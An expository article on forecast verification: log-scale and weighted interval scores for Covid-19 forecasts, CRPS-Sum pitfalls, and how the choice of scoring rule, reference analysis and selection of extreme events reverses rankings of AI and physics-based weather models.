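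Logarithms also suit the way epidemics grow. Suppose cases stay at 1,000 a week, and two forecasters misjudge the weekly growth rate by 0.35, one upwards and one downwards. Two weeks ahead, they predict 2,014 and 497 cases. The first forecast has about twice the absolute error of the second, although both misjudged growth equally. On the log scale, both absolute errors are 0.7, the error in the growth rate multiplied by the lead time.

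The CRPS stays proper because the transformation only changes the target from the number of cases to its logarithm, and a distribution for one determines the distribution for the other. Bosse and colleagues explain that any strictly increasing transformation works, provided that it doesn't depend on the forecasts or on anything unknown when forecasters make them. Taking logarithms of the CRPS values instead makes the score improper. In their simulation, the logarithm of the outcome had a standard deviation of 1, but a forecast with a standard deviation of 0.9 scored best.

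Transforming the data requires more care with RMSE, because it changes which single value is the best forecast. If 100 and 10,000 cases are equally likely, the best forecast is the mean, 5,050, under squared error, but 1,000 under squared error on the log scale.

Zero has no logarithm, so evaluators usually add a small number to every forecast and outcome before taking logs. The number they add affects how heavily errors at low counts weigh in the score. If a forecaster predicts 3 cases and none occur, adding 1 gives an error of 1.39, about the same as for predicting 4,000 when 1,000 occur. Adding 0.001 instead raises the error for the 3-case forecast to 8.0, and adding 10 lowers it to 0.26.

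### The weighted interval score

Covid-19 forecast hubs ask the participating teams for a fixed set of quantiles instead of a full distribution. The exact CRPS is therefore not available, and the hubs use an approximation called the weighted interval score (WIS). It starts from central prediction intervals. An interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$ gets the interval score

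$$\text{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,d$$

where $d$ is the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval, or zero if the outcome lies inside. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, point out that the first term measures sharpness and that the penalty for a miss is heavier for intervals that claim more certainty of containing the outcome. The WIS combines $K$ intervals with the median $m$:

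$$\text{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

For example, a forecast might have a median of 1,000 cases, a 50% interval from 800 to 1,300 and a 90% interval from 500 to 2,000. If 2,200 cases occur, the interval scores are 4,100 for the 50% interval and 5,500 for the 90% interval, and the WIS is (600 + 1,025 + 275)/2.5 = 760 cases. Averaging twice the quantile loss over the five quantiles gives the same number, which is why the WIS approaches the CRPS as the number of evenly spaced quantiles grows.

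*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* describes how the score also splits into parts for overprediction, underprediction and the width of the forecast. In the example, the score of 760 cases is made up of 80 from width and 680 from underprediction.

### Rankings of European Covid-19 forecasts

Bosse and colleagues compared the two scales on forecasts from the European Covid-19 Forecast Hub. They used seven models that had predicted both cases and deaths in 32 locations, one to four weeks ahead. The forecasts covered 92 weeks from March 2021 to December 2022, and each had 23 quantiles. They added 1 before taking logarithms. Because some forecasts were missing, they compared each pair of models on the forecasts both had made, then averaged the ratios of their scores.

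Taking logarithms largely evened out the weights. For case forecasts two weeks ahead, the WIS of the Hub's combined forecast rose roughly as the 0.88th power of the predicted median, so a forecast with a median of 100,000 had about 3,200 times the WIS of one with a median of 10. On the log scale, the two scores differed only by a factor of about two, and the forecast with the smaller median scored worse. With square roots, which suit counts whose variance equals their mean, the scores still differed by more than a factor of ten.

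For single forecasts, the order of the models was mostly the same on both scales. Once the researchers averaged over places and dates, the relative scores changed considerably, and more so at longer lead times. The Hub's combined forecast stayed first on both scales. For cases, two models changed most:

- ILM-EKF improved on the log scale, because its predictions were often too high and logarithms reduce the penalty for overshooting.
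- The Hub's baseline model got worse, because it often gave substantial probability to zero cases. On the log scale, zero is very far from a thousand.

The two scales also penalise errors at different stages of an epidemic. In Germany in May 2022, the combined forecast predicted further growth when cases had already peaked and were falling. This added a lot to its ordinary WIS but much less to its log WIS. In July 2021, it missed the start of a rise from low numbers, which hardly affected its ordinary WIS but sharply raised its log WIS.

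Bosse and colleagues removed about 13% of the observations as data anomalies, and up to 0.2% of each model's forecasts because they were wildly wrong. They note that an ordinary evaluation should keep such forecasts. A few very large errors can dominate an average of absolute errors, so the rankings on the two scales might differ even more without this filtering.

### When absolute numbers matter

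Hospital planners need to know how many patients will arrive. A forecast of half the actual admissions leaves 1,000 people without a planned bed if 2,000 arrive, but only 10 if 20 arrive. Bracher and colleagues therefore consider it desirable for places with many cases to weigh more in the average. The log scale also treats a rise from 10 to 20 patients in a quiet summer the same as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000 at the peak, although only the second is likely to fill the hospitals.

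The case for logarithms is stronger when forecasts are used for early warning. An official deciding whether to act before a wave needs a model that predicts growth well while numbers are still low, and the ordinary CRPS gives those weeks almost no weight. If the concern is only that large countries dominate, scoring cases per 100,000 people removes much of that effect and still gives more weight to peaks than to quiet periods. The scaled CRPS also evens out the weights, but it can't easily be interpreted as a relative error. Bosse and colleagues recommend using log-scale scores alongside the ordinary ones, and suggest that users could combine the two with their own weights.

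### Adding up series before scoring

Forecasters of many related series, such as the sales of every product in a shop, often want one score for the whole set. A popular choice in machine learning is CRPS-Sum, which Salinas and colleagues proposed in 2019. The evaluator sums the series within each ensemble member, sums the outcomes, and computes the CRPS of the total.

CRPS-Sum scores only the forecast of the total, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a forecaster is certain that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas and 50 sunhats, and it sells 50 umbrellas and 100 sunhats. The total is 150 in both cases, so the CRPS-Sum is zero, although each forecast was wrong by 50. CRPS-Sum is proper but not strictly proper, because many wrong forecasts can get the same expected score as the true distribution.

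Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues (2022), in *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, tested how much this matters on daily exchange rates for eight countries. They compared GP-Copula, a machine-learning model from the paper that introduced CRPS-Sum, with two trivial forecasts. The first uses the average of the eight latest rates for every country, and the second uses each country's own latest rate, both with a tiny amount of random noise added. They also computed the energy score, a version of the CRPS that measures distances between whole sets of values.

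| Forecast | CRPS-Sum | CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-Copula | 0.0070 | 0.0092 | 0.0043 |
| Same average for all eight | 0.0049 | 0.4425 | 0.2037 |
| Each country's latest rate | **0.0048** | **0.0077** | **0.0032** |

The first trivial forecast is useless for any single country, with a CRPS 48 times that of GP-Copula, but its CRPS-Sum is 30% lower than GP-Copula's. Eight copies of the average of eight rates add up to the same total as the rates, so the forecast of the total is good even though the forecasts for individual countries are wrong.

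The second trivial forecast wins on all three scores, so its success is not due to a flaw in CRPS-Sum. Exchange rates change little from day to day, which makes the latest value hard to beat. The experiment covers one dataset and one leading model, but the cancellation follows from the arithmetic and can happen with any data.

Koochali and colleagues also found that CRPS-Sum is more sensitive to some errors in the correlation between series than to others. For example, suppose a forecaster treats two normally distributed series, each with a standard deviation of 1, as independent. This error raises the expected CRPS-Sum by 23% if their true correlation is −0.8, but by only 2% if it is +0.8.

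They advise against using CRPS-Sum where possible, and criticise papers that report it without the CRPS of the separate series. It is still the right score for someone who needs only the total, such as a grid operator who must match the combined output of many wind farms. It is not useful when the total has no meaning, as with the sum of eight exchange rates.

### Reversals in time-series benchmarks

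Benchmarks for general forecasting models cover series as different as electricity demand and shop sales, so they have to put errors on a common scale. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 tasks from seven fields, divides each series' errors by the average absolute change between values one seasonal cycle apart in its past data. It scales both the absolute error of a single-valued forecast, which gives the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), and the quantile loss at nine levels from 10% to 90%, which approximates a scaled CRPS.

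Three of the older methods rank in opposite orders on the two scores. A method's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins. Its skill is its average improvement over repeating the previous season's value.

| Method | Win rate, quantile loss | Win rate, MASE | Skill, quantile loss | Skill, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT, a neural network | **51.4%** | 45.7% | **32.2%** | 20.5% |
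| Ensemble of statistical models | 45.5% | 47.7% | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| CatBoost, based on decision trees | 34.4% | **52.4%** | 23.0% | **23.7%** |

CatBoost gives the best single-value forecasts of the three, but TFT is the better choice for someone who needs a range of likely outcomes. Eight newer pretrained models, which need no separate training for each task, beat all three, and their order by win rate is the same on both scores. Newer versions have since moved ahead, and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists TimesFM-3, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 among the leaders on *fev-bench*.

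CRPS and MASE agree partly because of how they are calculated. GIFT-Eval, another widely used benchmark, computes MASE from the predicted median, according to *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026). The median is also one of the quantiles used to approximate CRPS, and its quantile loss is proportional to the absolute error. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that the same three models ranked highest on both scores across 98 tasks with fresh data. On the same benchmark, the model in *t0* (2026) came fifth on CRPS and sixth on MASE.

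*Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) shows a larger change. It scores forecasts of activity on the software platform GitHub as new data arrive. Repeating the previous season's value had the fifth-best average rank of eleven methods on MASE but the worst on CRPS, which Garza and colleagues attribute to poor calibration. These are early results, up to 12 February 2026, and the data are unusual, since every method's median CRPS was worse than that of always forecasting zero.

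The largest reversal is probably a scoring error. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ranks the model TimesFM-2.5 first of twelve on RMSE but ninth on CRPS, and Toto-1.0 last on RMSE but second on CRPS. But the paper's CRPS values for the price of Bitcoin fall into two groups, with seven methods at about 0.10 to 0.14 and five below 0.02. Chronos-2, in the first group, has a CRPS of 0.112 although its forecasts missed the price by only 1% on average. If that CRPS were a fraction of the price, a normally distributed forecast for the next 24 hours would need a standard deviation of almost half the price to produce it. More likely, the evaluation used different scales for the two groups.

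## The data used as the truth

Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell of the Earth, so evaluators usually score global weather forecasts against an analysis or a reanalysis, which has errors of its own. Replacing one reference with another can reverse a ranking, most often for temperature near the ground.

### The candidates

| Reference | Origin | Systems it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
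| ERA5 | past observations combined with a 2016 version of ECMWF's model, on a 31 km grid | AI models that learned from ERA5 and start from it |
| ECMWF's operational analysis | observations combined in real time with the current model, on a 9 km grid in 2022 | the IFS, and AI models fine-tuned on ECMWF's recent analyses |
| Zero-hour HRES field (HRES-fc0) | the state from which HRES starts | the same systems |
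| Stations | instruments at single points | systems tuned or corrected with station data |

WeatherBench 2 uses HRES-fc0 as its operational analysis, although HRES-fc0 lacks an extra step for surface observations that ECMWF's official analysis includes. Rasp and colleagues expect the difference to matter mainly for surface temperature in the first time steps.

Wahl (2026) of the German weather service points out that developers train AI models to reproduce an analysis but tune physics-based models against observations. A score against ERA5 therefore partly measures how well a model has learned ERA5.

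The gap between two analyses can be large compared with the forecast error at short lead times. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) compares the IFS ensemble mean with ERA5 in 2022. For 500 hPa geopotential, the RMSE was already 26 m²/s² at the start of the forecast and 47 m²/s² after one day.

A little algebra shows how a reference can favour one system. Let $\delta$ be the forecast's error against the true atmosphere and $e$ the reference's error. The mean squared difference between forecast and reference is

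$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta-e)^2\right]=\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]+\mathbb{E}[e^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\delta e]$$

A system's measured mean squared error equals its true mean squared error plus the reference's, minus twice the average product of their errors. The second term is the same for every system, but the third lowers the measured error of systems that share the reference's errors. Suppose two systems both have a true RMSE of 1 degree and the reference has an error of 0.6 degrees. If the first system's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the reference's and the second system's have none, their measured RMSEs are 0.87 and 1.17 degrees.

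The advantage shrinks as forecast errors grow. If both true RMSEs rise to 3 degrees and the shared part stays the same, the measured values are 2.96 and 3.06. Rasp and colleagues found this pattern when they scored the IFS against ERA5. The IFS's disadvantage was largest at short lead times. The disadvantage lasted longer for 2-metre temperature, probably because the two analyses differ in their average temperature.

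### Observations from after the start

ECMWF produced ERA5 in 12-hour windows, from 21 to 09 UTC and from 09 to 21 UTC. The ERA5 state for 00 UTC therefore uses observations made up to nine hours later (its look-ahead), while the state for 06 UTC has a look-ahead of only three hours. HRES also starts with a look-ahead of three hours. WeatherBench 2 starts forecasts at 00 and 12 UTC, so an AI model that starts from ERA5 has six more hours of observations than HRES, and no forecaster could have those extra observations in real time.

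Price and colleagues compared GenCast forecasts from 00 and 12 UTC with those from 06 and 18 UTC, and found that the longer look-ahead consistently improved both the CRPS and the ensemble-mean RMSE. Gupta and colleagues measured the effect in hours for FourCastNet 3, an AI ensemble from NVIDIA, and found that starting from ERA5 at 00 or 12 UTC gained about 3–6 hours of lead time. In another test, they removed three hours of look-ahead from their own AI-made analyses, and the resulting forecasts reached the same error about three hours earlier, with a CRPS about 3% higher on average. They mention possible shifts of 12 hours or more in their introduction, but these experiments support a smaller figure.

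The developers of *GraphCast* found that the improvement from the longer look-ahead persisted at long lead times, while *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* reports a small effect, particularly at long lead times. Both can be right, because a gain of a few hours reduces the error by a smaller percentage later in the forecast.

To make the comparison equal, GraphCast's developers started its forecasts at 06 and 18 UTC and scored them only against ERA5 states with a three-hour look-ahead. They excluded cases such as a six-hour forecast from 06 UTC, because the noon reference would have had nine hours of look-ahead for GraphCast but three for HRES.

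### Scoring each system against its own analysis

If an evaluator scores HRES against ERA5, HRES already has an error at the start of the forecast. GraphCast's developers avoided this by scoring GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. WeatherBench 2 follows the same convention for most variables, and the World Meteorological Organization's standard for physics-based models also uses each centre's own analysis.

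The CRPS is proper when every system forecasts the same outcome. If each system is scored against its own reference, a developer can also improve the score by making the reference easier to forecast. Gupta and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the reference is always the climatological mean and every ensemble member equals it. The CRPS is then zero, although the forecast contains no information about the day's weather.

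Milder blurring of the analysis also improves the score. Suppose the uncertainty in tomorrow's temperature has two independent parts, one from large weather systems and one from small-scale detail, each with a standard deviation of 1 degree. An ideal forecast has a spread of 1.41 degrees and an expected CRPS of 0.80. A second system's analysis lacks the small-scale detail, and the system forecasts only the large-scale part, with a spread of 1 degree. Its expected CRPS is 0.56 against its own analysis, which looks 29% better than the ideal forecast, but 0.82 against the actual temperature, which is slightly worse.

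HealDA, a neural network developed by researchers at NVIDIA, NOAA and MITRE, made it possible to test this effect. It turns 24 hours of satellite and other observations into an analysis with smoother humidity and temperature fields than ERA5's. Gupta and colleagues scored three ensembles for 2022: the IFS ensemble, FourCastNet 3 started from ERA5, and FourCastNet 3 started from HealDA.

For humidity at 700 hPa, the first two were about equal against ERA5, and the HealDA-started forecasts were about 18 hours behind. Against the HealDA analysis, all three ensembles improved by the equivalent of 12–24 hours. The IFS ensemble has no connection with HealDA and should have scored worse after the switch, so its improvement is the strongest evidence that the smoother reference was easier to match. For 500 hPa geopotential, where HealDA has slightly too much small-scale noise, the scores stayed the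 same or got slightly worse.

The effect also changed scorecards. With ERA5 as the common reference, forecasts started from HealDA had a higher (worse) CRPS than those started from ERA5 for most variables and levels. When Gupta and colleagues scored each version against its own analysis, the forecasts started from HealDA appeared up to about 20% better for some temperature and humidity fields high in the atmosphere.

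They apply this criticism to Huracan, an AI system that also forecasts from observations. Its developers reported a CRPS that matched or beat the IFS ensemble's for most variables, with each system scored against its own analysis. For 2-metre temperature one day ahead, the values were about 0.23 for Huracan in 2024 and 0.30 for the IFS ensemble in 2022. Without a score against a common reference, we can't tell how much of that difference comes from better forecasts.

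Scoring each forecast against the analysis it started from does much less harm when both analyses come from physics-based systems. Gneiting and colleagues compared GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecasts started from ERA5 with forecasts started from ECMWF's analysis, scoring each against its own starting analysis. They measured skill with the potential CRPS, which recalibrates each forecast to its reference. In 29 of 30 combinations of model, variable and lead time, the two skills differed by no more than 0.018. The exception was Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts one day ahead, with skills of 0.865 and 0.843.

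Gupta and colleagues recommend scoring all systems against a fixed common reference that no AI model produced, with scores against each system's own analysis as a supplement. The common reference keeps a system from scoring better because its own analysis is blurred, but it can still favour some systems over others.

### Reversals under a common reference

Van Velthoven and colleagues scored their 48-hour forecasts of land temperature in 2022 a second time, with HRES-fc0 instead of ERA5 as the reference for every system. All four AI ensembles had beaten the IFS ensemble on CRPS against ERA5, but three of them now fell far behind:

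| AI ensemble | Starting data | CRPS relative to the IFS ensemble, against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| ArchesWeatherGen | ERA5 | 58.4% higher |
| U-Cast | ERA5 | 43.2% higher |
| GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast | ERA5 | 60.7% higher |
| WeatherNext 2 | HRES-fc0 | 30.6% lower |

WeatherNext 2 was the only one of the four that its developers had fine-tuned on HRES-fc0. This fine-tuning is the most likely explanation for the pattern, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because WeatherNext 2 also had more recent training data and a different design.

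Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in single-valued forecasts for 2020. The GraphCast and Pangu-Weather versions started from ERA5. The table gives the RMSE of land temperature at 48 hours, in degrees. For the heat records, both columns use the same cases, in which ERA5 exceeded its own record for the place and month.

| Model | All cases, ERA5 | All cases, HRES-fc0 | Heat records, ERA5 | Heat records, HRES-fc0 |
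|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1.60 | **0.96** | 2.27 | **0.87** |
| GraphCast | **0.98** | 1.36 | **1.42** | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.02 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES goes from last place to first when only the reference changes. The same reversal occurred for cold records. It also occurred in the heat cases where both an AI model and HRES had forecast a record, so selecting cases by their outcome does not explain it. For record winds, HRES had the lowest RMSE against both references.

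The reference also determines which events an evaluator counts. Wessel and colleagues looked for temperatures in 2022 above the ERA5 record for 1979–2017. They found about 623,000 cases in ERA5 and about 796,000 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,000 appeared in both. HRES-fc0 is cooler than ERA5 over much of the tropics and warmer over parts of the Arctic, and its finer grid resolves mountains better.

These record thresholds come from ERA5, so a system whose average climate differs from ERA5's can forecast too many or too few records even when it predicts the day's weather well. Van Velthoven and colleagues warn that this difference may explain part of the AI ensembles' advantage on record heat.

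The results of Wessel and colleagues also depended on the reference data. When verified against HRES-fc0, WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast, both adapted to ECMWF's analysis, clearly beat the IFS ensemble. Against ERA5, their lead in overall CRPS shrank, and the IFS ensemble was better at forecasting 72 hours ahead whether heat records would be broken. In 2020, an older GenCast trained only on ERA5 had a clear lead against ERA5 but the worst results against HRES-fc0.

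Statistical correction can have the same effect as training. Wessel and colleagues corrected the IFS ensemble with past HRES-fc0 data and found it no better than the raw ensemble when scored against ERA5. When they corrected it with past ERA5 data instead, it beat both operational AI systems against the same reference. A large part of each lead therefore came from adapting the forecasts to the reference.

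Even under the potential CRPS, the choice of reference changed the ranking of HRES and the ERA5-started versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather for 2-metre temperature, though generally not for sea-level pressure or 10-metre wind. Gneiting and colleagues also compared each AI model's two versions. The ERA5-started version did better against ERA5, especially for GraphCast's temperature forecasts one day ahead. Neither version was consistently better against ECMWF's analysis, possibly because ERA5's longer look-ahead made up for the mismatch with the reference.

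### Checks against measurements

When a result changes between analyses, it can be tested against station measurements. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations and took each station's records from its own history. WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast beat the IFS ensemble on heat extremes, as they had when verified against HRES-fc0. Between 50 and 52% of station records lay above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS ensemble.

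The lead was smaller at stations than against HRES-fc0, however. In 72-hour forecasts of whether a record would be broken, WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than the IFS ensemble against HRES-fc0 and 10% better at stations. Some of the reduction may come from comparing a grid cell with a single point, and from where the stations are. The station test compared only ensembles, so it doesn't show how GraphCast and the other single-valued AI models compare with HRES.

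Both analyses already use these stations, but a forecast started three days earlier cannot have used the measurements that verify it. Gupta and colleagues relied on the same principle to check HealDA, scoring six-hour forecasts against observations made after the starting analysis. Forecasts started from HealDA had slightly larger errors than those started from ERA5 for every variable, the same order found with ERA5 as the reference.

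*Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction* (2023) notes that weather centres routinely verify forecasts against both analyses and observations, and argues that AI models need to be verified against both as well. Bröcker and colleagues also want benchmarks to include observations, but caution that users need expertise to interpret them.

### Correcting scores for observation error

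Measurements also contain errors, so a proper score rewards the best forecast of the measurement rather than of the truth (Ferro, 2017, *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*). Suppose the true chance of a hot day is 10%. If a station wrongly reports heat on 5% of cool days and misses 20% of hot days, it reports heat 12.5% of the time. A forecast of 12.5% gets the best expected Brier score, although the true chance is 10%.

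Ferro's remedy is a corrected score whose average over the possible measurements equals the score against the truth. Let $r_0$ be the chance of a false report, $r_1$ the chance of a missed event, and $f$ the forecast probability. The corrected Brier score is

$$s(f,1)=\frac{(1-r_0)(1-f)^2-r_1f^2}{1-r_0-r_1},\qquad s(f,0)=\frac{(1-r_1)f^2-r_0(1-f)^2}{1-r_0-r_1}$$

for a reported event and a reported non-event. In the example, 10% is again the best forecast.

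For numerical quantities, Ferro corrects the Dawid–Sebastiani score instead of the CRPS. This score depends only on the forecast's mean and variance. An evaluator can keep the CRPS by averaging it over the true values that are plausible given the measurement. This average has the same expected value as the CRPS against the truth, but computing it requires a model of both the measurement errors and the true values.

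According to slides from a 2007 ECMWF workshop, the simpler method of adding random noise to the ensemble members treats the mismatch between forecasts and observations as a fault of the forecast, for example its inability to represent detail at the station, and can lower the ensemble's resolution. Removing the error from the observations treats the observations as faulty instead.

Wessel and colleagues used corrected Brier scores to account for the disagreement between ERA5 and HRES-fc0, treating each in turn as the truth. Ferro's formula assumes that errors in the reference are unrelated to the forecast, which is rarely true of analyses. Wessel and colleagues therefore let the error rates vary with the forecast probability, following *Uncertainties in the observational reference* (Ramon, Lledó and colleagues, 2024). With this correction, the AI ensembles scored better than the IFS ensemble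 on heat extremes whichever dataset was treated as the truth.

This support is weaker than it seems because the correction is inexact. An exact correction of the HRES-fc0 scores towards ERA5 would reproduce the ordinary ERA5 scores, which favoured the IFS ensemble at the highest thresholds 72 hours ahead, but the corrected scores favoured the AI ensembles. One possible reason is that the error rates are averaged over all grid cells, although the two analyses disagree most over mountains. The version with varying error rates is also no longer proper.

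### Agreement between references

If two references give the same ranking, the ranking does not depend on which one is used. Van Velthoven and colleagues conclude only this from agreement between ERA5 and HRES-fc0, and add that disagreement does not show which is closer to the real atmosphere. Wessel and colleagues consider HRES-fc0 more reliable because it has a newer model, more observations and a finer grid. Their station results support this for the operational AI systems.

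ERA5 and HRES-fc0 can agree and still contain the same error. They use many of the same observations and versions of the same model, so Gupta and colleagues think the difference between them probably understates ERA5's true error. *Using Conditional Verification to describe Situation-dependant Model Biases for Surface Weather* (Hewson, 2025) explains that biases in forecasts of surface weather also affect reanalyses, because the same kind of model produces both.

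The 2-metre temperature is especially prone to such problems. ECMWF analyses it separately from ERA5's main assimilation, by comparing a short forecast with station measurements. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026) looks for errors in this analysis by comparing ERA5 with six-hour GraphCast forecasts from 2014 to 2016, a period GraphCast was trained on. Van Velthoven and colleagues cite the artefacts found this way as an example of errors that can survive a switch from ERA5 to HRES-fc0.

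## Rankings on extreme events

Extreme weather hardly affects a forecast system's average score over a year. In 2020, only about one in 1,100 of the twice-daily ERA5 temperatures over land exceeded the local heat record for the month, so a system could forecast every record badly and still rank first overall. An obvious remedy is to score only the cases in which extreme weather occurred. A 2026 ranking made this way put physics-based forecasts ahead of AI, but three other groups using different scores or different kinds of forecast got results that mostly favour AI.

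### HRES and AI models on broken records

An earlier comparison had found no clear winner. *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?* (Olivetti and Messori) computed RMSE only where the temperature or wind in 2020 was extremely high or low, for example in the top 5% of values. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast were competitive with HRES in most regions. Their results varied with region, lead time and type of event, and were best for temperature extremes near the tropics at short lead times.

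Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied rarer events. For every land cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, roughly the period on which the AI models had been trained. They collected all values at 00 and 12 UTC in 2020 that broke these records, which gave 162,751 cases of heat, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind. The large sample was meant to keep the results from depending on the choice of event, as they do in case studies. In slides for a May 2026 talk, they note that AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

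Across all cases, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature at most lead times, and all three AI models did better than HRES for wind. Across record-breaking cases alone, HRES had the lowest RMSE for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its lead was largest in the first days and smaller after day five. Forecasts for 2018 showed the same pattern. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* showed the public this contrast in two charts, one for all weather and one for heat extremes.

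The AI models also forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft cap on the AI forecasts near the most extreme values in the training data, a cap that a model based on physical equations does not have.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues expect AI ensembles to have the same problem, although they did not test any. In their 2025 preprint, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, they based this expectation on their own results. In the published version, they explain it by the fact that AI ensembles learn from the same ERA5 data.

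### The forecaster's dilemma

Evaluating forecasts only on cases chosen by their outcome rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who predicts a heat record every day is right on every record day, and an evaluator who looks only at those days never sees the false alarms. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named this the forecaster's dilemma in 2017, because forecasters have to choose between the forecast they believe and the one that will look best after a disaster.

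The same selection makes an honest forecast look too timid. Suppose the temperature's departure from normal is $Y=S+N$, where $S$ is the part that can be forecast and $N$ is unpredictable noise. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, in °C. The ideal mean forecast is $S$. Large departures usually occur when both parts are large, and since the two have equal variance, each contributes half on average:

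$$\mathbb{E}[S\mid Y=y]=\frac{\text{Var}(S)}{\text{Var}(S)+\text{Var}(N)}\,y=\frac y2$$

On days that turn out 4 degrees above normal, the ideal forecast is 2 degrees too low on average, and on days 6 degrees above normal it is 3 degrees too low. The shortfall grows in proportion to the departure from normal, even though the forecast has no upper limit.

Van Velthoven and colleagues prove a more general version. With the forecaster's information held fixed, an ideal mean forecast is too low on average for outcomes above a threshold, and raising the threshold cannot shrink the shortfall. Underprediction that grows with the threshold is therefore not enough to show that a model cannot extrapolate.

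The next table adds two forecasts. The realistic run is $S$ plus new noise with the same variance as $N$, like a single run of a perfect weather model. The doubled forecast is $2S$.

| Forecast | RMSE, all days | Average forecast on days at +4°C | RMSE on days at +4°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal mean | **1.00** | 2 | 2.12 |
| Realistic run | 1.41 | 2 | 2.35 |
| Doubled mean | 1.41 | 4 | **1.41** |

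The doubled forecast beats the ideal mean on the extreme days even though it contains no new information, and its RMSE over all days is 41% higher.

The realistic run does worse than the ideal mean even on the extreme days, because its random variation only adds error. This counts against the argument by Wessel and colleagues that HRES does well on records because a single physical run does not shrink towards the mean, and that selecting observed records favours such a forecast. The forecaster's dilemma explains why the AI models' shortfall grew with the margin, but not why HRES did better. HRES could only have done better if it had more information, exaggerated its extremes or benefited from the reference data, or if the AI models were smoother than an ideal mean.

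One of Wessel and colleagues' own results also suggests that more is involved. For heat records in 2022, HRES was warmer than the IFS ensemble mean in more than 80% of cases. A random member of an ideal ensemble would be warmer than the mean about half the time.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and write that RMSE on selected observations should not be the only criterion. They added two checks that do not depend on it:

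- They compared precision (the share of forecast records that occurred) with recall (the share of observed records that were forecast) while shifting all forecasts up or down. HRES had higher precision at the same recall.
- They scored only cases in which both HRES and GraphCast's operational version had forecast a record. HRES again had the smaller errors.

These checks make it unlikely that selection alone produced the ranking. However, the main comparison scored HRES against its own analysis and the AI models against ERA5, and the temperature ranking can reverse when all models are scored against the same reference.

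### Threshold-weighted CRPS

An evaluator can focus on extremes without choosing cases by their outcome. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in 2011, scores every case but counts only the part of the distribution beyond a threshold $t$:

$$\text{twCRPS}_t(F,y)=\int_t^\infty\left[F(z)-H_y(z)\right]^2dz$$

This adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds above $t$. It stays proper because the evaluator fixes $t$ before seeing the outcome. For cold extremes, the integral covers the thresholds below $t$ instead.

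The threshold-weighted CRPS of an ensemble is the ordinary CRPS calculated after raising any member or outcome below the threshold $t$ to $t$. With members of 18, 20 and 23°C and a threshold of 20.5°C, the score is 0.44 for an outcome of 21°C. It is 0.28 for any outcome at or below the threshold, because the 23°C member predicted an exceedance that did not happen.

The penalty for false alarms is what separates this score from a CRPS averaged over observed extremes. Suppose the old record is 40°C and two forecasters issue normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The first, from an example by Van Velthoven and colleagues, is centred on 41°C, and the second on 38°C. Their threshold-weighted scores are:

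| Outcome | Centred on 41°C | Centred on 38°C |
|---|---|---|
| 43°C, a new record | **1.45** | 2.98 |
| 38°C, no record | 0.60 | **0.00** |

Someone who looks only at record temperatures sees only the first row and prefers the warmer forecast, however often it raises a false alarm. If these are the only two possible outcomes, the warmer forecast has the better average score over all cases only when 43°C occurs more than 28% of the time.

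The threshold-weighted CRPS ignores differences below the threshold, so it can't replace the ordinary CRPS. It also falls as the threshold rises, because less of the distribution counts. Systems can therefore be compared only at the same threshold, and a lower score at a higher threshold does not mean that rarer events are easier to forecast.

### Information about extremes in single-valued forecasts

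Biegert and colleagues combined this score with the potential CRPS by applying it to the same kind of fitted distributions. Because these distributions depend only on the order of a model's forecasts, the combined score does not penalize a model for always being too mild. For monthly records, whose thresholds change during the year, they first subtracted the record from each forecast and outcome.

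One study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES for 2020, with ERA5 as the common reference. For monthly records, GraphCast did better than HRES for pressure, temperature, wind and rainfall at every lead time tested. The ranking changed little between moderate and extreme thresholds. For values above the local 99th percentile, the study counted how often each model scored best across grid cells, variables and lead times. FuXi came first in 28.2% of these comparisons, GraphCast in 26.3% and HRES in 19.3%. Results were most mixed for wind, with each of the four models best in many places.

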